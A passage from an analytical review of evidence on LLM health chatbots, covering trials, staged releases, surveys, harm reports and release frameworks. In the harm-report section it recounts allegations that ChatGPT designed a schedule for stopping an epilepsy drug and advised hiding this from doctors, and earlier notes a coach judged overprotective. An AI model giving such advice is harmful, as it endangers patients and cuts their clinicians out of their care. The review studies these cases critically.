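LLM coaches have had less success in trials that track people's behaviour than in studies that collect ratings. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested an exercise app whose LLM coach, Beebo, was developed from GPTCoach. The app also had weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as people completed their plans.

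The 54 participants owned an Apple Watch and weren't very active. Two other people enrolled but dropped out in the first week. The study ran for four weeks in May and June 2025, with 26 people using the full app and 28 using a version without the LLM. The control version kept the garden, the plans and the same reflective questions, but people chose activities from a menu and received reminders written from templates. This is a demanding comparison, because the control group had most of the features that already make exercise apps work.

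The share of participants who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 36% before the study to 72% during it. It rose from 31% to 74% with the LLM and from 41% to 71% without it. On average, participants walked 1,680 more steps a day than before the study.

Because activity also rose without the LLM, most of the increase probably had other causes. These probably included the rest of the app, payments of at least $126, and participants' knowledge that researchers were watching. The season may also have helped, since the team compared the study period with the three months before it, which would have included the end of winter for many participants.

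The trial doesn't rule out an effect of Beebo on exercise. The LLM group's daily exercise rose by about 2 minutes less than the control group's, but the uncertainty ranges from roughly 12 minutes less to 8 minutes more. An extra 8 minutes a day, or nearly an hour a week, would be well worth having. Jörke and colleagues say detecting a small effect would have taken hundreds of participants, and they chose a smaller study so they could interview people in depth.

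The interviews and surveys suggest that Beebo changed how people thought about exercise. One participant came to see digging in the garden as exercise. Participants' belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale with the LLM and by 0.8 points without it. The team did not test the survey results for significance because there were so many. They hope these changes in thinking lead to lasting habits, but four weeks is too short to test this.

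Before the trial, four experts helped the team list possible harms, and the team built filters to catch and rewrite dangerous messages. In tests on written examples, the filters flagged at least 96% of the harmful ones. They also had a drawback in use. One participant complained that Beebo told her to see a doctor whenever she mentioned feeling unwell, and another found it overprotective. The study's main measures were watch readings, surveys and app records, which can show that somebody stopped exercising but not necessarily that an injury caused by the plan was the reason.

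### A nutrition chatbot that did well before the trial

In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) added two LLM features to a chatbot that reported on people's food diaries in fixed sentences. One feature reworded those sentences to make them livelier, and the other offered support when people described a problem such as eating under stress.

Both features looked promising beforehand. Twenty people recruited online preferred the LLM's wording about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time. For the support feature, the team trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thousands of problems paired with expert-checked replies, and chose it over five others after comparing their output. Developers of a health coach might have roughly this evidence when deciding whether to release it.

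The seven-week trial took place in May and June 2024. Of the 87 people who joined, 81 finished: 26 with the basic chatbot, 27 with the reworded messages and 28 with both features. Participants received a voucher for each week they completed, which may explain why so few left. The researchers measured how closely people kept to their targets for calories and five nutrients, how they felt, and how much they used the chatbot.

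The group with both LLM features ended 3.3 percentage points closer to its calorie targets than it began, and the basic group ended 0.6 points closer, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The team made 33 comparisons between groups across diet, mood and use. Two had p-values below 0.05, but one or two such results would be expected by chance if the LLM features had no effect. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that they found no consistent benefit.

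The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, and it had practical problems. The chatbot lost access to the food diaries for several days, and the researchers retrained the support model partway through. The support model also had no access to the diaries, so its advice was often generic. A current model with access to them might do better. But the trial shows that people can prefer an LLM's messages in a side-by-side test without eating differently when they receive them for seven weeks.

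The participants' comments also point to possible harms. One participant objected to a message suggesting that snacking can give the body energy, because it might encourage an unhealthy habit. Among people who wanted to gain weight, those with the support feature kept less closely to most of their nutrient targets than those without it. This subgroup was small, so the result is worth checking but is not evidence that the feature harmed them. Before the trial, one of the online raters had noticed that a reworded message gave someone's protein intake as 40% of their goal instead of the original 60%.

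Users asked for meal recommendations, but the researchers left them out for safety reasons. They also considered an open-ended chatbot too dangerous for a trial. This was a responsible choice, but it means the trial tested something much more restricted than the general chatbots many people already ask about food.

### Chatbots for people on dialysis

Dietary mistakes can be far more serious for people with kidney failure, because potassium can build up in their blood. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two chatbots with dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals between October and December 2025. Both ran on GPT-4o and looked up kidney guidelines before answering, but only the personalised one also used the patient's laboratory results, illnesses and medicines.

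If a patient asked whether they could eat bananas, the general chatbot said that bananas are high in potassium and that people with kidney disease should limit them. The personalised chatbot first asked for a recent potassium level if it didn't have one. When the level was high, it advised against bananas and suggested alternatives.

The team randomly assigned 45 patients to one of the chatbots or to standard care alone, and analysed the 42 who completed the four weeks, 14 in each group. Patients rated how much they needed information, from 1 (none) to 5 (urgent).

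| Need for information after four weeks | Personalised chatbot | General chatbot | Standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| About medicines | 2.93 | 3.86 | 3.71 |
| About diet | 2.93 | 3.86 | 3.57 |
| About test results and symptoms | 3.43 | 3.93 | 3.71 |

The personalised chatbot did significantly better than the general one for medicines and diet (p = 0.02 for both), but neither did significantly better than standard care. The most favourable result therefore comes from comparing two AI systems, and part of the gap between them exists because patients with the general chatbot reported slightly more need for information than patients with no chatbot.

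Those results are uncertain because, in each of the two chatbot groups, the ratings for medicines had exactly the same average and standard deviation as the ratings for diet. Hwang and colleagues say that this is not a data-entry error and that patients rated the two topics similarly. But similar ratings don't usually make both figures identical in two separate groups, so the original data would be worth checking.

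A lower need for information may also not always be good. A patient may stop wanting information because the chatbot answered correctly or because it gave a wrong answer with great confidence. Knowledge of kidney disease would help distinguish these cases, but it didn't differ significantly between the groups. Neither did patients' confidence in managing their illness or how well they followed their treatment. The team considers four weeks too short for such changes and recommends a trial with 50 to 60 patients per group and 12 to 24 weeks of follow-up.

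Three patients left the trial. One lost interest in the general chatbot, and two in the personalised group went to hospital for conditions that Hwang and colleagues call unrelated to the study. They may well be right, as people on dialysis are often seriously ill. If two of the 45 patients were going to be hospitalised anyway, there was a 12% chance that both would be among the 16 in the personalised group.

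Still, the main analysis left out these two patients because they didn't finish. Excluding such patients is a common way to handle missing questionnaires, but in a safety analysis these two would be the most important people in the trial. Since the chatbot advised on food and medicines, a reviewer who didn't know their group should have checked their conversations and potassium levels before ruling out a connection.

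### Therabot and its human supervisors

The most impressive health results come from Therabot, an LLM chatbot for mental health that researchers at Dartmouth developed. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025) reports on 210 adults they recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to receive Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

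Therabot prompted people daily for four weeks, and they could also start conversations themselves. For the next four weeks, they could still use it but received no prompts. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), people used it for an average of six hours in total. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in those at risk of an eating disorder.

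These percentages include any change that would have happened without Therabot. Like Ruth's blood pressure, symptoms can improve on their own after a bad spell. If depression symptoms had fallen by 20% among people on the waiting list, for example, Therabot's effect would be 31 percentage points rather than 51.

A waiting-list group accounts for this natural recovery, but not for the effects of getting attention and expecting to improve. People who know they are waiting may also put off looking for other help, which would make Therabot look better. The researchers compare the improvements with those from ordinary outpatient therapy, but the trial had no therapy group. The trial supports the claim that people did better with Therabot than while waiting for it. Nearly three-quarters of Therabot's users had no other treatment at the time, so going without treatment may be a realistic alternative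 for many of them.

The trial also tested Therabot only under human supervision. The researchers checked conversations and were ready to step in if somebody was at risk or if Therabot responded badly. When it detected talk of suicide, the app displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, told Dartmouth that acute safety concerns and bad responses did not come up often. The announcement doesn't include the number of either, or the dropout rate.

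If the team had to step in for three people, those interventions might be why the trial ended without a serious injury. An app company that released the same chatbot without supervisors couldn't count on the same result. Heinz himself says that no generative AI system is ready to work fully on its own in mental health. The researchers repeated the warning in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), saying that such systems can become dangerous to people in a crisis when no clinician oversees them.

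### Why a trial can show a benefit and miss a rare harm

A trial can be large enough to measure an average benefit precisely and still have little chance of including anybody who is seriously harmed. Every participant has a blood pressure or step count that helps to estimate the benefit, but a rare harm can be observed only in the few people who experience it.

Suppose the makers of Ruth's app hope that it lowers blood pressure by 5 points more than a leaflet does, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this benefit, they would need about 64 people in each group. If the app causes a serious injury in one of every 1,000 users, there is a 94% chance that none of the 64 people using it will be seriously injured by it. To have the same chance of detecting an increase in serious injuries from one to two per 1,000 people, they would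 need about 23,500 people in each group.

The trials that tested LLM systems are in a similar position. The table shows the limits that would apply if researchers had checked carefully for serious harm in every participant who used an LLM and found none. These limits come from the same calculation as the rule of three.

| Trial | People in the analysis with an LLM | Highest harm rate compatible with no cases |
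|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 26 | 10.9% |
| Kidney chatbots | 28 | 10.1% |
| Nutrition chatbot | 55 | 5.3% |
| Therabot | 106 | 2.8% |
| Visit preparation | 802 | 0.37% |

Even the visit preparation study could not have ruled out a serious harm that affects one person in 300. In practice, it provides much less assurance than the table suggests, because it measured how prepared people felt and did not track everyone's health afterwards.

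A good average can also hide harm that did occur. Suppose 60 of the 64 people with Ruth's app lower their blood pressure by 6 points, while the other four feel so well that they halve their tablets and their pressure rises by 10. The average still falls by 5 points, as the makers had hoped. The makers would notice the problem only if they also counted how many people got worse and asked why.

Trials often exclude the people most at risk. The visit preparation study excluded people who were pregnant or had a known mental health disorder, and the kidney trial excluded patients whose other illnesses would have made it hard to take part. Trials also tend to be short. A four-week trial would miss a tendon injury that someone developed in week six by following an exercise plan too eagerly.

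Researchers can still learn more about harm from a small trial than they usually do. They can define harm beforehand and ask both groups about it in the same way, since people given a leaflet also have calf strains and hospital admissions. They can keep following participants who drop out. They can also report each time a supervisor stepped in, because this may be the only sign that an injury was prevented. If several trials record the same harms in the same way, other researchers can combine the results.

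*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced that Google and the US healthcare provider Included Health were planning to test conversational AI with patients across the United States. The study still needed an ethics board's approval. It would randomly assign consenting patients and compare the AI with standard clinical practice, which neither the AMIE study in Boston nor the visit preparation study did. The announcement doesn't give the number of patients or define the harms the study would count, and both will determine how much the trial can show about safety.

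## Evidence from everyday use

Some problems appear only when people use a system in their own lives. Developers can look for them through staged releases, surveys and reports of harm. This evidence can cover far more people than most trials, but researchers usually know much less about what happened to each person.

### How Google released Insights explorer

In a staged release, developers open a system to successively larger groups and check it before each step. Google did this with Insights explorer, an experimental Fitbit feature that used an LLM to answer questions about people's sleep, activity and heart readings. (Google also drew on this project to test whether guidelines and training make raters more consistent.)

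Before the release, Winslow and colleagues tested the feature on 19,490 questions that might provoke bad answers. Some openly asked for dangerous or hateful content, while others looked innocent but could lead to a harmful reply. The team's clinical raters also checked the answers for potential harm and medical accuracy. To test ordinary use, the team wrote 385 realistic questions, such as when the user had last run more than a mile. The paper doesn't report how the feature scored or what score the team required, so outsiders can't tell how safe it was at release.

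From October 2024 to February 2025, adults in the United States could join through Fitbit Labs, a programme for trying experimental features. They needed an Android phone and a Fitbit Premium subscription, and had to accept a notice that the feature was experimental and for information only. About 15,900 people enrolled, 13,300 used the feature, and 10,600 carried on after trying it.

Google logged the questions and answers without identifying the users. Users could also comment on the answers. The team also surveyed 383 people, interviewed 30 and had 20 keep diaries. Users liked seeing trends, charts and links between their habits and their readings. But many wanted to ask about data that the feature couldn't use, and some found the answers obvious, generic or repetitive. Many also said they "did not know what to ask".

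Winslow and colleagues say that the earlier tests had not revealed these problems. Real use was probably the best way to discover that people didn't know what to ask, because the testers had started with a list of questions. But the first round of ratings focused on misuse, harm and factual errors, and didn't cover usefulness or personalisation. A few volunteers using the feature for two weeks might also have noticed the repetition.

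Google then built a larger system called Ask Coach. It can use more kinds of data, including exercise sessions and personal goals, and can write code for calculations that the first version couldn't do. When it can't answer a question, it explains why and what it can do instead. Insights explorer had already offered sample questions, but these apparently weren't enough. Ask Coach also suggests up to three follow-up questions.

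The team also gave Ask Coach a memory. If a user says on different days that they like bananas and love bananas, the system stores a single note, "Likes bananas", and can use it later. A note that a user takes a blood-pressure tablet could prevent some bad advice, but the system could also give bad advice based on an old dose. It replaces old notes when new ones contradict them, but only if the user mentions the change.

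These additions made Ask Coach a different system, so the months of feedback on Insights explorer couldn't show that Ask Coach was safe. Google tested it again with 415 questions, including some based on what real users had asked. This time the raters also judged usefulness, relevance and personalisation.

### Why feedback can't give a rate of harm

Opt-in feedback works well for problems that users notice and find annoying, but many harms go unnoticed. Someone who follows bad advice may feel fine for months, or feel ill without connecting the illness to the advice. Winslow and colleagues don't report a count of harms, and the feedback they collected couldn't have provided a reliable one.

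Suppose Insights explorer had harmed 20 of its 13,300 users, or about one in 670, and five of them had realised it. Even if the 383 people in the survey had been a random sample of users, there would have been an 86% chance that it included none of those five and so found no harm.

People who answer surveys aren't a random sample. Someone with a complaint may be more likely to respond, while someone who gave up after one try, or who is in hospital, may never see the invitation. The reported rate could therefore be too high or too low, and collecting more responses the same way wouldn't show which. Winslow and colleagues also describe the users as early adopters who may be more engaged with their health data than most people.

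Developers could get a better estimate of harmful answers by having clinicians read a random sample of the logs, as Lange and colleagues did with conversations about Parkinson's disease. To estimate injuries, they would have to contact a random sample of users weeks later, including those who had stopped using the system, and get replies from most of them. They would also need a comparison group.

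### SymptomAI's national study

Google followed up with users in its study of SymptomAI, an experimental LLM agent that asks about symptoms and lists possible diagnoses. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (*SymptomAI*, 2026) invited Fitbit users across the United States through a notification in the app. The study ran from June 2025 to April 2026 and did not pay participants. About 40,000 people enrolled, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. More than two-thirds of those who did were women.

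The team randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the agent. One version let the user lead, much as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of diagnoses, using questions either taken from standard medical practice or chosen by the LLM. All four were significantly more accurate than the user-led version, and the source of the questions made no significant difference.

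Interviewing users helps because they often say very little. One participant started with the single word "Fatigue". When SymptomAI asked how long it had lasted, how bad it was and what other symptoms they had, the participant replied "Headache". They mentioned only later that the fatigue had lasted about a year. The participant reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder, but a clinician judged that the conversation contained too little information to support it. An expert writing a test case about thyroid disease would probably have included much more detail.

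#### The comparison with clinicians

Three family physicians reviewed 517 conversations in detail. For each conversation, two of them read the transcript without SymptomAI's suggestions and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third ranked their lists and SymptomAI's without knowing the source of each. SymptomAI's list ranked first in 53% of cases, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

The third physician then checked whether each list included the diagnosis that the participant had reported. When only one of two lists, SymptomAI's or a physician's, included the diagnosis, it was SymptomAI's about 72% of the time. This is strong evidence that SymptomAI can interpret a conversation at least as well as these physicians under the same conditions.

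The conditions favoured SymptomAI, though. The physicians couldn't ask their own questions, examine the patient, see medical records or look anything up. Breda and colleagues acknowledge that physicians might have sought different information if they had led the interviews, but expect this to have had only a subtle effect. No physician interviewed any participants, so this expectation is untested.

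The scoring also gives little information about urgency. SymptomAI's list of five suggestions counted as correct if it included the reported diagnosis in any position. For somebody with heart disease, a list with heartburn first and heart disease fifth would have scored the same as one with heart disease first. An LLM judge found the reported diagnosis among the five suggestions for 72.6% of the 1,228 participants who had reported a usable diagnosis, but the first suggestion was right for only 43.2%.

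#### Who confirmed the diagnoses

The researchers relied on participants to report their healthcare provider's diagnosis. Some already had a diagnosis when they described their symptoms, which may have made SymptomAI's task easier, since a person who knows they have migraines also knows which symptoms to mention. The researchers asked the others again after two weeks, which is long enough for a doctor to identify an ear infection but may be too short for an illness that requires several tests. Participants may also have misremembered the diagnosis, and their doctors may have been wrong.

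The other 12,689 participants, or 91%, provided no usable diagnosis. Many had probably recovered or ignored the message, but some may have stayed away from a doctor because SymptomAI's suggestions reassured them. Finding those people matters most for judging safety. Participants who reported a diagnosis were similar to the rest in age, weight and apparent type of illness, but this doesn't show that SymptomAI was equally accurate for both groups. The team also excluded conversations with too little information for a medical assessment, so the accuracy figures leave out some of the people the agent served worst.

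To check whether the results applied beyond Fitbit users, the team used survey answers from 1,509 people who had recently received a diagnosis. SymptomAI's accuracy was slightly higher for this group, at 77.7% according to the results tables, though one passage in the paper swaps this figure with the 72.6%. These people never talked to SymptomAI, because the researchers rearranged their survey answers to look like conversations. The result therefore shows that the system can interpret symptoms from a broader group, but it doesn't test whether the system can interview them.

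The team then used SymptomAI's first suggestion as a label for all 13,917 participants and compared these labels with the participants' watch data. People labelled as having a respiratory infection tended to have changes in heart rate and sleep around the time they reported symptoms. This suggests that many of them were ill, but it doesn't confirm any one person's diagnosis. Breda and Sunshine (2026) say in a July post for Google, also titled *SymptomAI*, that the labels are not confirmed clinical diagnoses.

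### What patients in Germany thought of chatbots

Both Google studies recruited Fitbit users who chose to try an experimental feature. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) instead asked patients whether they had used chatbots on their own. The survey covered adults with at least one mental health diagnosis who came to a psychotherapy outpatient clinic at a university hospital in Essen, Germany, over six months. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health.

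Of these users, 185 rated their experience from 0 to 100. They gave the highest average score to understandability (71.7) and the lowest to trustworthiness (50.0). Usefulness scored 57.1, feeling emotionally understood 53.6, and the experience overall 58.7. These ratings are much less favorable than those from most trial sessions, but the patients, questions and systems were different, so the gap can't be attributed to everyday use alone.

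The most worrying result concerned use in a crisis. Of the 197 users who answered the question about this, 121 had turned to a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, and 82 of those (68%) found it unhelpful. Those 82 also rated chatbots much less understandable than did users who had never tried one in a crisis (54.3 against 71.2). Distress may have made the answers harder to follow, or a bad experience may have lowered all their ratings. If distress was the cause, testing an app with calm volunteers could miss the problem.

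Some of the patients' comments suggest that a chatbot can seem useful while making an illness worse. Four patients described using one to count calories or lose weight, one of whom mentioned having bulimia. Another asked a chatbot whether swollen lymph nodes could be cancer. Diel and colleagues suggest that some patients repeatedly seek reassurance this way, which can be part of an anxiety disorder.

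The survey had an advantage over an opt-in study because the clinic asked everyone who came, including people who had used a chatbot once and stopped. But 236 of the 1,048 patients didn't answer the main question, and 60 of the 245 chatbot users gave no ratings. The survey would also have missed people who had died and people a chatbot had helped so much that they no longer wanted therapy.

Diel and colleagues also acknowledge that they wrote the rating questions themselves without validating them, surveyed only one clinic, and couldn't check which version of a chatbot anyone had used. Most users named ChatGPT, whose behaviour has changed considerably between versions. Very few named a chatbot designed for mental health, so tests of specialised products don't cover what most of these patients used.

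### Four reports of harm

Surveys can show that people find chatbots unhelpful, but serious injuries are usually reported one at a time, by doctors, users, journalists or courts. To judge such a report, readers need to separate what the chatbot said, what injured the person, and whether the chatbot's answer led to the injury.

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) retells a case that doctors described in 2025. A 60-year-old man who had read about the harmful effects of salt asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, and he replaced table salt, sodium chloride, with sodium bromide. He later went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors established that he had bromide poisoning, but learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to explain what he had eaten.

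The doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation and wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what ChatGPT had told him. It may have recommended bromide as food, or named it as a chemical substitute for chloride without asking what he wanted it for. The cause of his illness is therefore much better established than ChatGPT's part in it.

Tessa was a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders. The US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew it in 2023 after Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, published screenshots of its advice. Tessa had suggested that she eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned and weigh herself every week. The screenshots didn't show that this advice had injured anyone.

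Tessa's advice would be fairly ordinary for many adults who want to lose weight, but it could be dangerous for the people the chatbot was meant to help. Researchers had designed Tessa to give prewritten replies and had tested it in a randomised trial, where it reduced concerns about weight and body shape. The company that ran it later added generative AI, so the trial couldn't show whether the new version was safe.

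In the two lawsuits against OpenAI, by contrast, both the advice and its effects are in dispute. Scott Winters, the former pastor in Florida who nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, filed the first in July 2026. According to Quartz (2026), he alleges that he consulted ChatGPT for months about symptoms such as dizziness, and that it told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and that he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. Benzinga (2026) reports that he also mentioned tenderness in his groin, and went to hospital the day after ChatGPT allegedly called the pain unlikely to be dangerous.

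In his complaint, Winters claims that the advice delayed his treatment. He also claims that it helped cause the clot, because he followed advice to move less and his doctors linked the clot to immobility. A court could accept either claim and reject the other. He also accuses OpenAI of negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine, according to MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis* (2026). A legal ruling wouldn't settle the medical questions.

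In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, filed the second lawsuit. According to the complaint, she reduced her dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure medicine, from 400 milligrams a day to zero (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). She died in February. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing the dose (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and advised her to hide the change from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*).

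Stopping anti-seizure medicine can lead to fatal seizures, so the alleged route to harm is plausible. But people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even when they take their medicine, and people stop taking medicines without advice from AI. A court would need the full conversations, the medical records and evidence about what Wan had decided before she asked ChatGPT.

| Case | What the chatbot said | The injury | Link between them |
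|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | The patient's account only | Doctors established bromide poisoning | Plausible, but the conversation is missing |
| Tessa | Published screenshots | No confirmed injury | None to assess |
| Pulmonary embolism | Allegations in a lawsuit | A near-fatal clot, according to the lawsuit | Alleged |
| Epilepsy death | Allegations in a lawsuit | Death in February 2026 | Alleged |

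### What a case report can show

A well-documented case can show that a kind of harm is possible and how it happens, so developers can look for the same weakness elsewhere. After the bromide case, for example, they could test whether a chatbot asks why someone wants to replace a food or medicine with a chemical. After the Tessa case, they could test whether a coach gives weight-loss advice to someone who mentions an eating disorder.

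Even an unproven allegation can suggest a useful test. The makers of Ruth's app could check whether it would help her stop taking her tablet or hide this from her doctor. If it did, that would be a dangerous fault regardless of what a court decides about ChatGPT.

Case reports can't show how often a harm happens. The bromide case might be the only one of its kind, or there might be hundreds that no doctor has recognised. Nobody knows how many people have asked a chatbot how to avoid salt, either, so nobody can calculate a rate. Larger collections can reveal patterns that a single case can't, but they have the same limitation. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) drew on 185 real-world reports, which still don't give the risk for an average user.

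A case report also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. The man with bromide poisoning might have asked a pharmacist, who would probably have stopped him, or he might have found the same idea on a website. Cases in which a chatbot prevented harm are missing too. If ChatGPT persuades someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, the hospital records a heart attack that doctors treated in time, and nobody writes a case report about the chatbot.

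Published cases probably also overrepresent unusual injuries. Bromide poisoning is now so rare that doctors look for a cause. If Ruth halved her blood pressure tablet on an app's advice and had a stroke, her doctors would know that she was 58 and had high blood pressure, and might not look for another cause. The app's makers would know only that she had stopped using it.

### The case for a reporting system

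DeVerna and colleagues argued in May 2026 that harms like this go unnoticed because nobody outside the AI companies can observe them systematically. When a doctor gives bad advice, there is usually a note in the patient's file. When a medicine harms people, doctors and patients can report it to a regulator, which may notice a pattern that no single doctor could see. Normally, only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. A confident, well-written answer also gives the user no sign that anything is wrong, so many people never complain.

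They expect the problem to be worst for people who have little access to healthcare, speak a language other than English, or find health information hard to understand. These people may depend more on chatbots and get worse answers, and they are less likely to see a doctor who might notice an error.

The argument is convincing, but DeVerna and colleagues overstate it when they say that users have no channel for reporting harm. Users of Insights explorer could comment on its answers, and people can complain to companies, talk to journalists or go to court. The two lawsuits describe ChatGPT's alleged advice in some detail, which suggests that some users can recover their conversations. However, users have no independent place to send such reports, where somebody would compare them with reports about other systems.

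People who track AI incidents have to rely on whatever becomes public. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes a case study on chatbots and self-harm. The case study draws on a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement by OpenAI about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot personas that promote harm. Such sources can reveal a serious problem, but they depend on what companies disclose and what journalists consider news.

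DeVerna and colleagues propose several remedies:

- **Records.** Users should have a right to their own health conversations, so that they can show them to a doctor.
- **Reporting.** Companies should disclose how their models handle health questions and which conversations they flag as worrying. Somebody should collect and investigate reports of harm, as regulators do for medicines.
- **Independent research.** Outside researchers should have continuing access to the systems that people really use, in all the languages they serve.
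- **Safer answers.** Companies should treat health questions as a separate, higher-risk category and answer them only from sources that medical societies have checked. Social media platforms should label AI-generated health content.
- **Liability.** Lawmakers should extend malpractice law to chatbots that give medical guidance. In the United States, they should also make clear that Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what users post, doesn't cover harmful health information from AI.

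The right to records is probably the easiest of these to defend, because the user decides who sees the conversation. This right would help doctors in a case like the bromide poisoning, if the patient was well enough to mention the chatbot and hadn't deleted the conversation.

The last two proposals could have serious drawbacks. Winslow and colleagues found no matching guideline for many general wellness answers, so a chatbot limited to approved sources might have to refuse harmless questions about sleep or exercise. If companies faced the same liability as doctors, some might stop answering health questions. That would prevent some harm but also take away help from people who can't afford a doctor.

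### Privacy and cost

Publishing health conversations to report harm can reveal the identities of the people the reporting is meant to protect. A conversation may mention an illness, an employer and a family quarrel, so removing the person's name doesn't always hide who they are. Diel and colleagues withheld 12 of the 100 written answers from their public dataset because details such as family circumstances or rare combinations of diagnoses might have identified the patients. Breda and colleagues agreed to share conversations with qualified researchers, but not the raw watch data, because they couldn't make all of that data anonymous.

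DeVerna and colleagues accept that greater transparency would give more people access to sensitive data, and say that any rules must specify who can see what and under which protections. One way to limit the risk is to collect full conversations only when the user agrees, and otherwise to publish only totals. But this would have the same weakness as opt-in feedback, because people who agree may differ from those who don't. Some of the most important cases would also involve people who had died or were too ill to consent.

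Investigating reports would also take a lot of clinicians' time. The clinicians in the SymptomAI study spent more than 250 hours on 517 conversations, or about half an hour on each. If a large company's filters flagged 1,000 health conversations a day, reviewing them at the same pace would take about 500 hours, or more than 60 clinicians working eight-hour days. A simple check for harm would be faster than writing and ranking lists of diagnoses, but finding out whether anyone had been injured could take much longer.

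Small developers would find the cost hardest to bear, and many reports would be false alarms. A sensible system could therefore investigate every death and serious injury but only a random sample of the milder reports. For each serious case, investigators would need the full conversation, its date, the version of the model, the person's illnesses and medicines, and what they did after reading the advice. Without the version, developers might spend weeks looking for a fault that an update had already removed.

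Even a well-funded reporting system wouldn't give a reliable rate of harm. Reports about medicines have long had the same problem because doctors miss some cases, and news coverage can cause a sudden rise in reports even when the medicine hasn't changed. A company that made reporting easy could also look more dangerous than one that made it difficult. Regulators would do better to use the reports to discover new kinds of harm, then have clinicians check random samples of conversations to estimate how often the same bad advice occurs.

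## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to release a system

The makers of Ruth's app now have the kind of evidence that many developers have before a release. Five clinicians have rated 50 of its plans, and 20 people have tried it for an hour each. The makers can't decide whether to release the app from these results alone, because they must also decide who will use it, what it will replace, how much harm they would accept, and what they will do if they are wrong.

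The intended use covers who will use the app, for what purpose, and with how much supervision. Evidence that the app helps healthy adults walk more doesn't show that it is safe for people who take heart medicine. The makers also need to compare the app with an alternative, which could be no advice, a web search, a general chatbot or a professional.

The makers should set the tolerable level of harm before they see the results, or they may decide that whatever rate they find is acceptable. They need separate limits for different harms. They might accept sore calves in one user in ten, but encouragement to stop a heart medicine in no more than one conversation in 100,000. They probably can't run a study large enough to confirm the second limit, so they also need a plan in case the app exceeds it. If they discover in March that the app has been giving bad advice to people on beta blockers since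 January, they must be able to find out who received it and warn them. Someone must also have the authority to switch the feature off that day.

### Google's three-phase framework

In November 2026, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues set out a framework for testing health AI from the first model to everyday use. Developers begin by listing what people will try to do with the system, including foreseeable misuse. They then test its accuracy, safety and usefulness in three phases: on the base model, on the product built from it, and after release. Each phase combines benchmarks (questions with fixed correct answers), LLM judges and expert review. For Ruth's app, the tests might look like this:

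| Phase | Benchmarks | LLM judges | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exam questions about blood pressure | Conversations in which a simulated user at first hides a medicine | Clinicians try to provoke dangerous answers |
| Product | Questions about sleep data with known answers | Thousands of plans, checked for advice on when to stop exercising | Clinicians rate plans for people like Ruth |
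| After release | The same questions after every update | Recent conversations, checked for declining quality | Clinicians read a random sample of conversations |

The framework has no universal pass mark. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want clinicians and developers to agree on thresholds for each product and phase, according to the risk. This is sensible because an app that suggests bedtimes needn't meet the same standard as one that interprets chest pain. But two companies could both follow the framework and release products that differ greatly in safety. Outsiders could compare them only if the companies published their thresholds and results.

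All three methods examine what the AI system writes, and none requires a member of the public to use it. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues do ask for usability tests as a product nears release, along with steps such as pilots or staged releases, and they hope monitoring will eventually cover people's health. But a product could pass every test in the table before anyone knew whether users understood its advice. Tests with users should be a fourth main method in the second and third phases.

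### How a stated purpose changes the evidence

In the United States, the evidence a developer needs depends heavily on what the developer says the product is for. The law doesn't treat software as a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026), revised in January, also covers some products that mention a disease. Developers can claim that healthy choices "may help living well with" a condition such as high blood pressure, if the link is well established. The FDA doesn't intend to review these products before release if they are low-risk.

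| What the makers say Ruth's app does | Probable position under FDA policy |
|---|---|
| Helps you walk more and sleep better | Wellness product, no review before release |
| Encourages exercise, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with high blood pressure | Wellness product, no review before release |
| Treats high blood pressure | Medical device, subject to the FDA's device requirements |

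With any of the three versions, Ruth could have the same conversation, misread the same recovery score and halve the same tablet. But only the third claim would clearly oblige the makers to meet device requirements, which can include clinical evidence.

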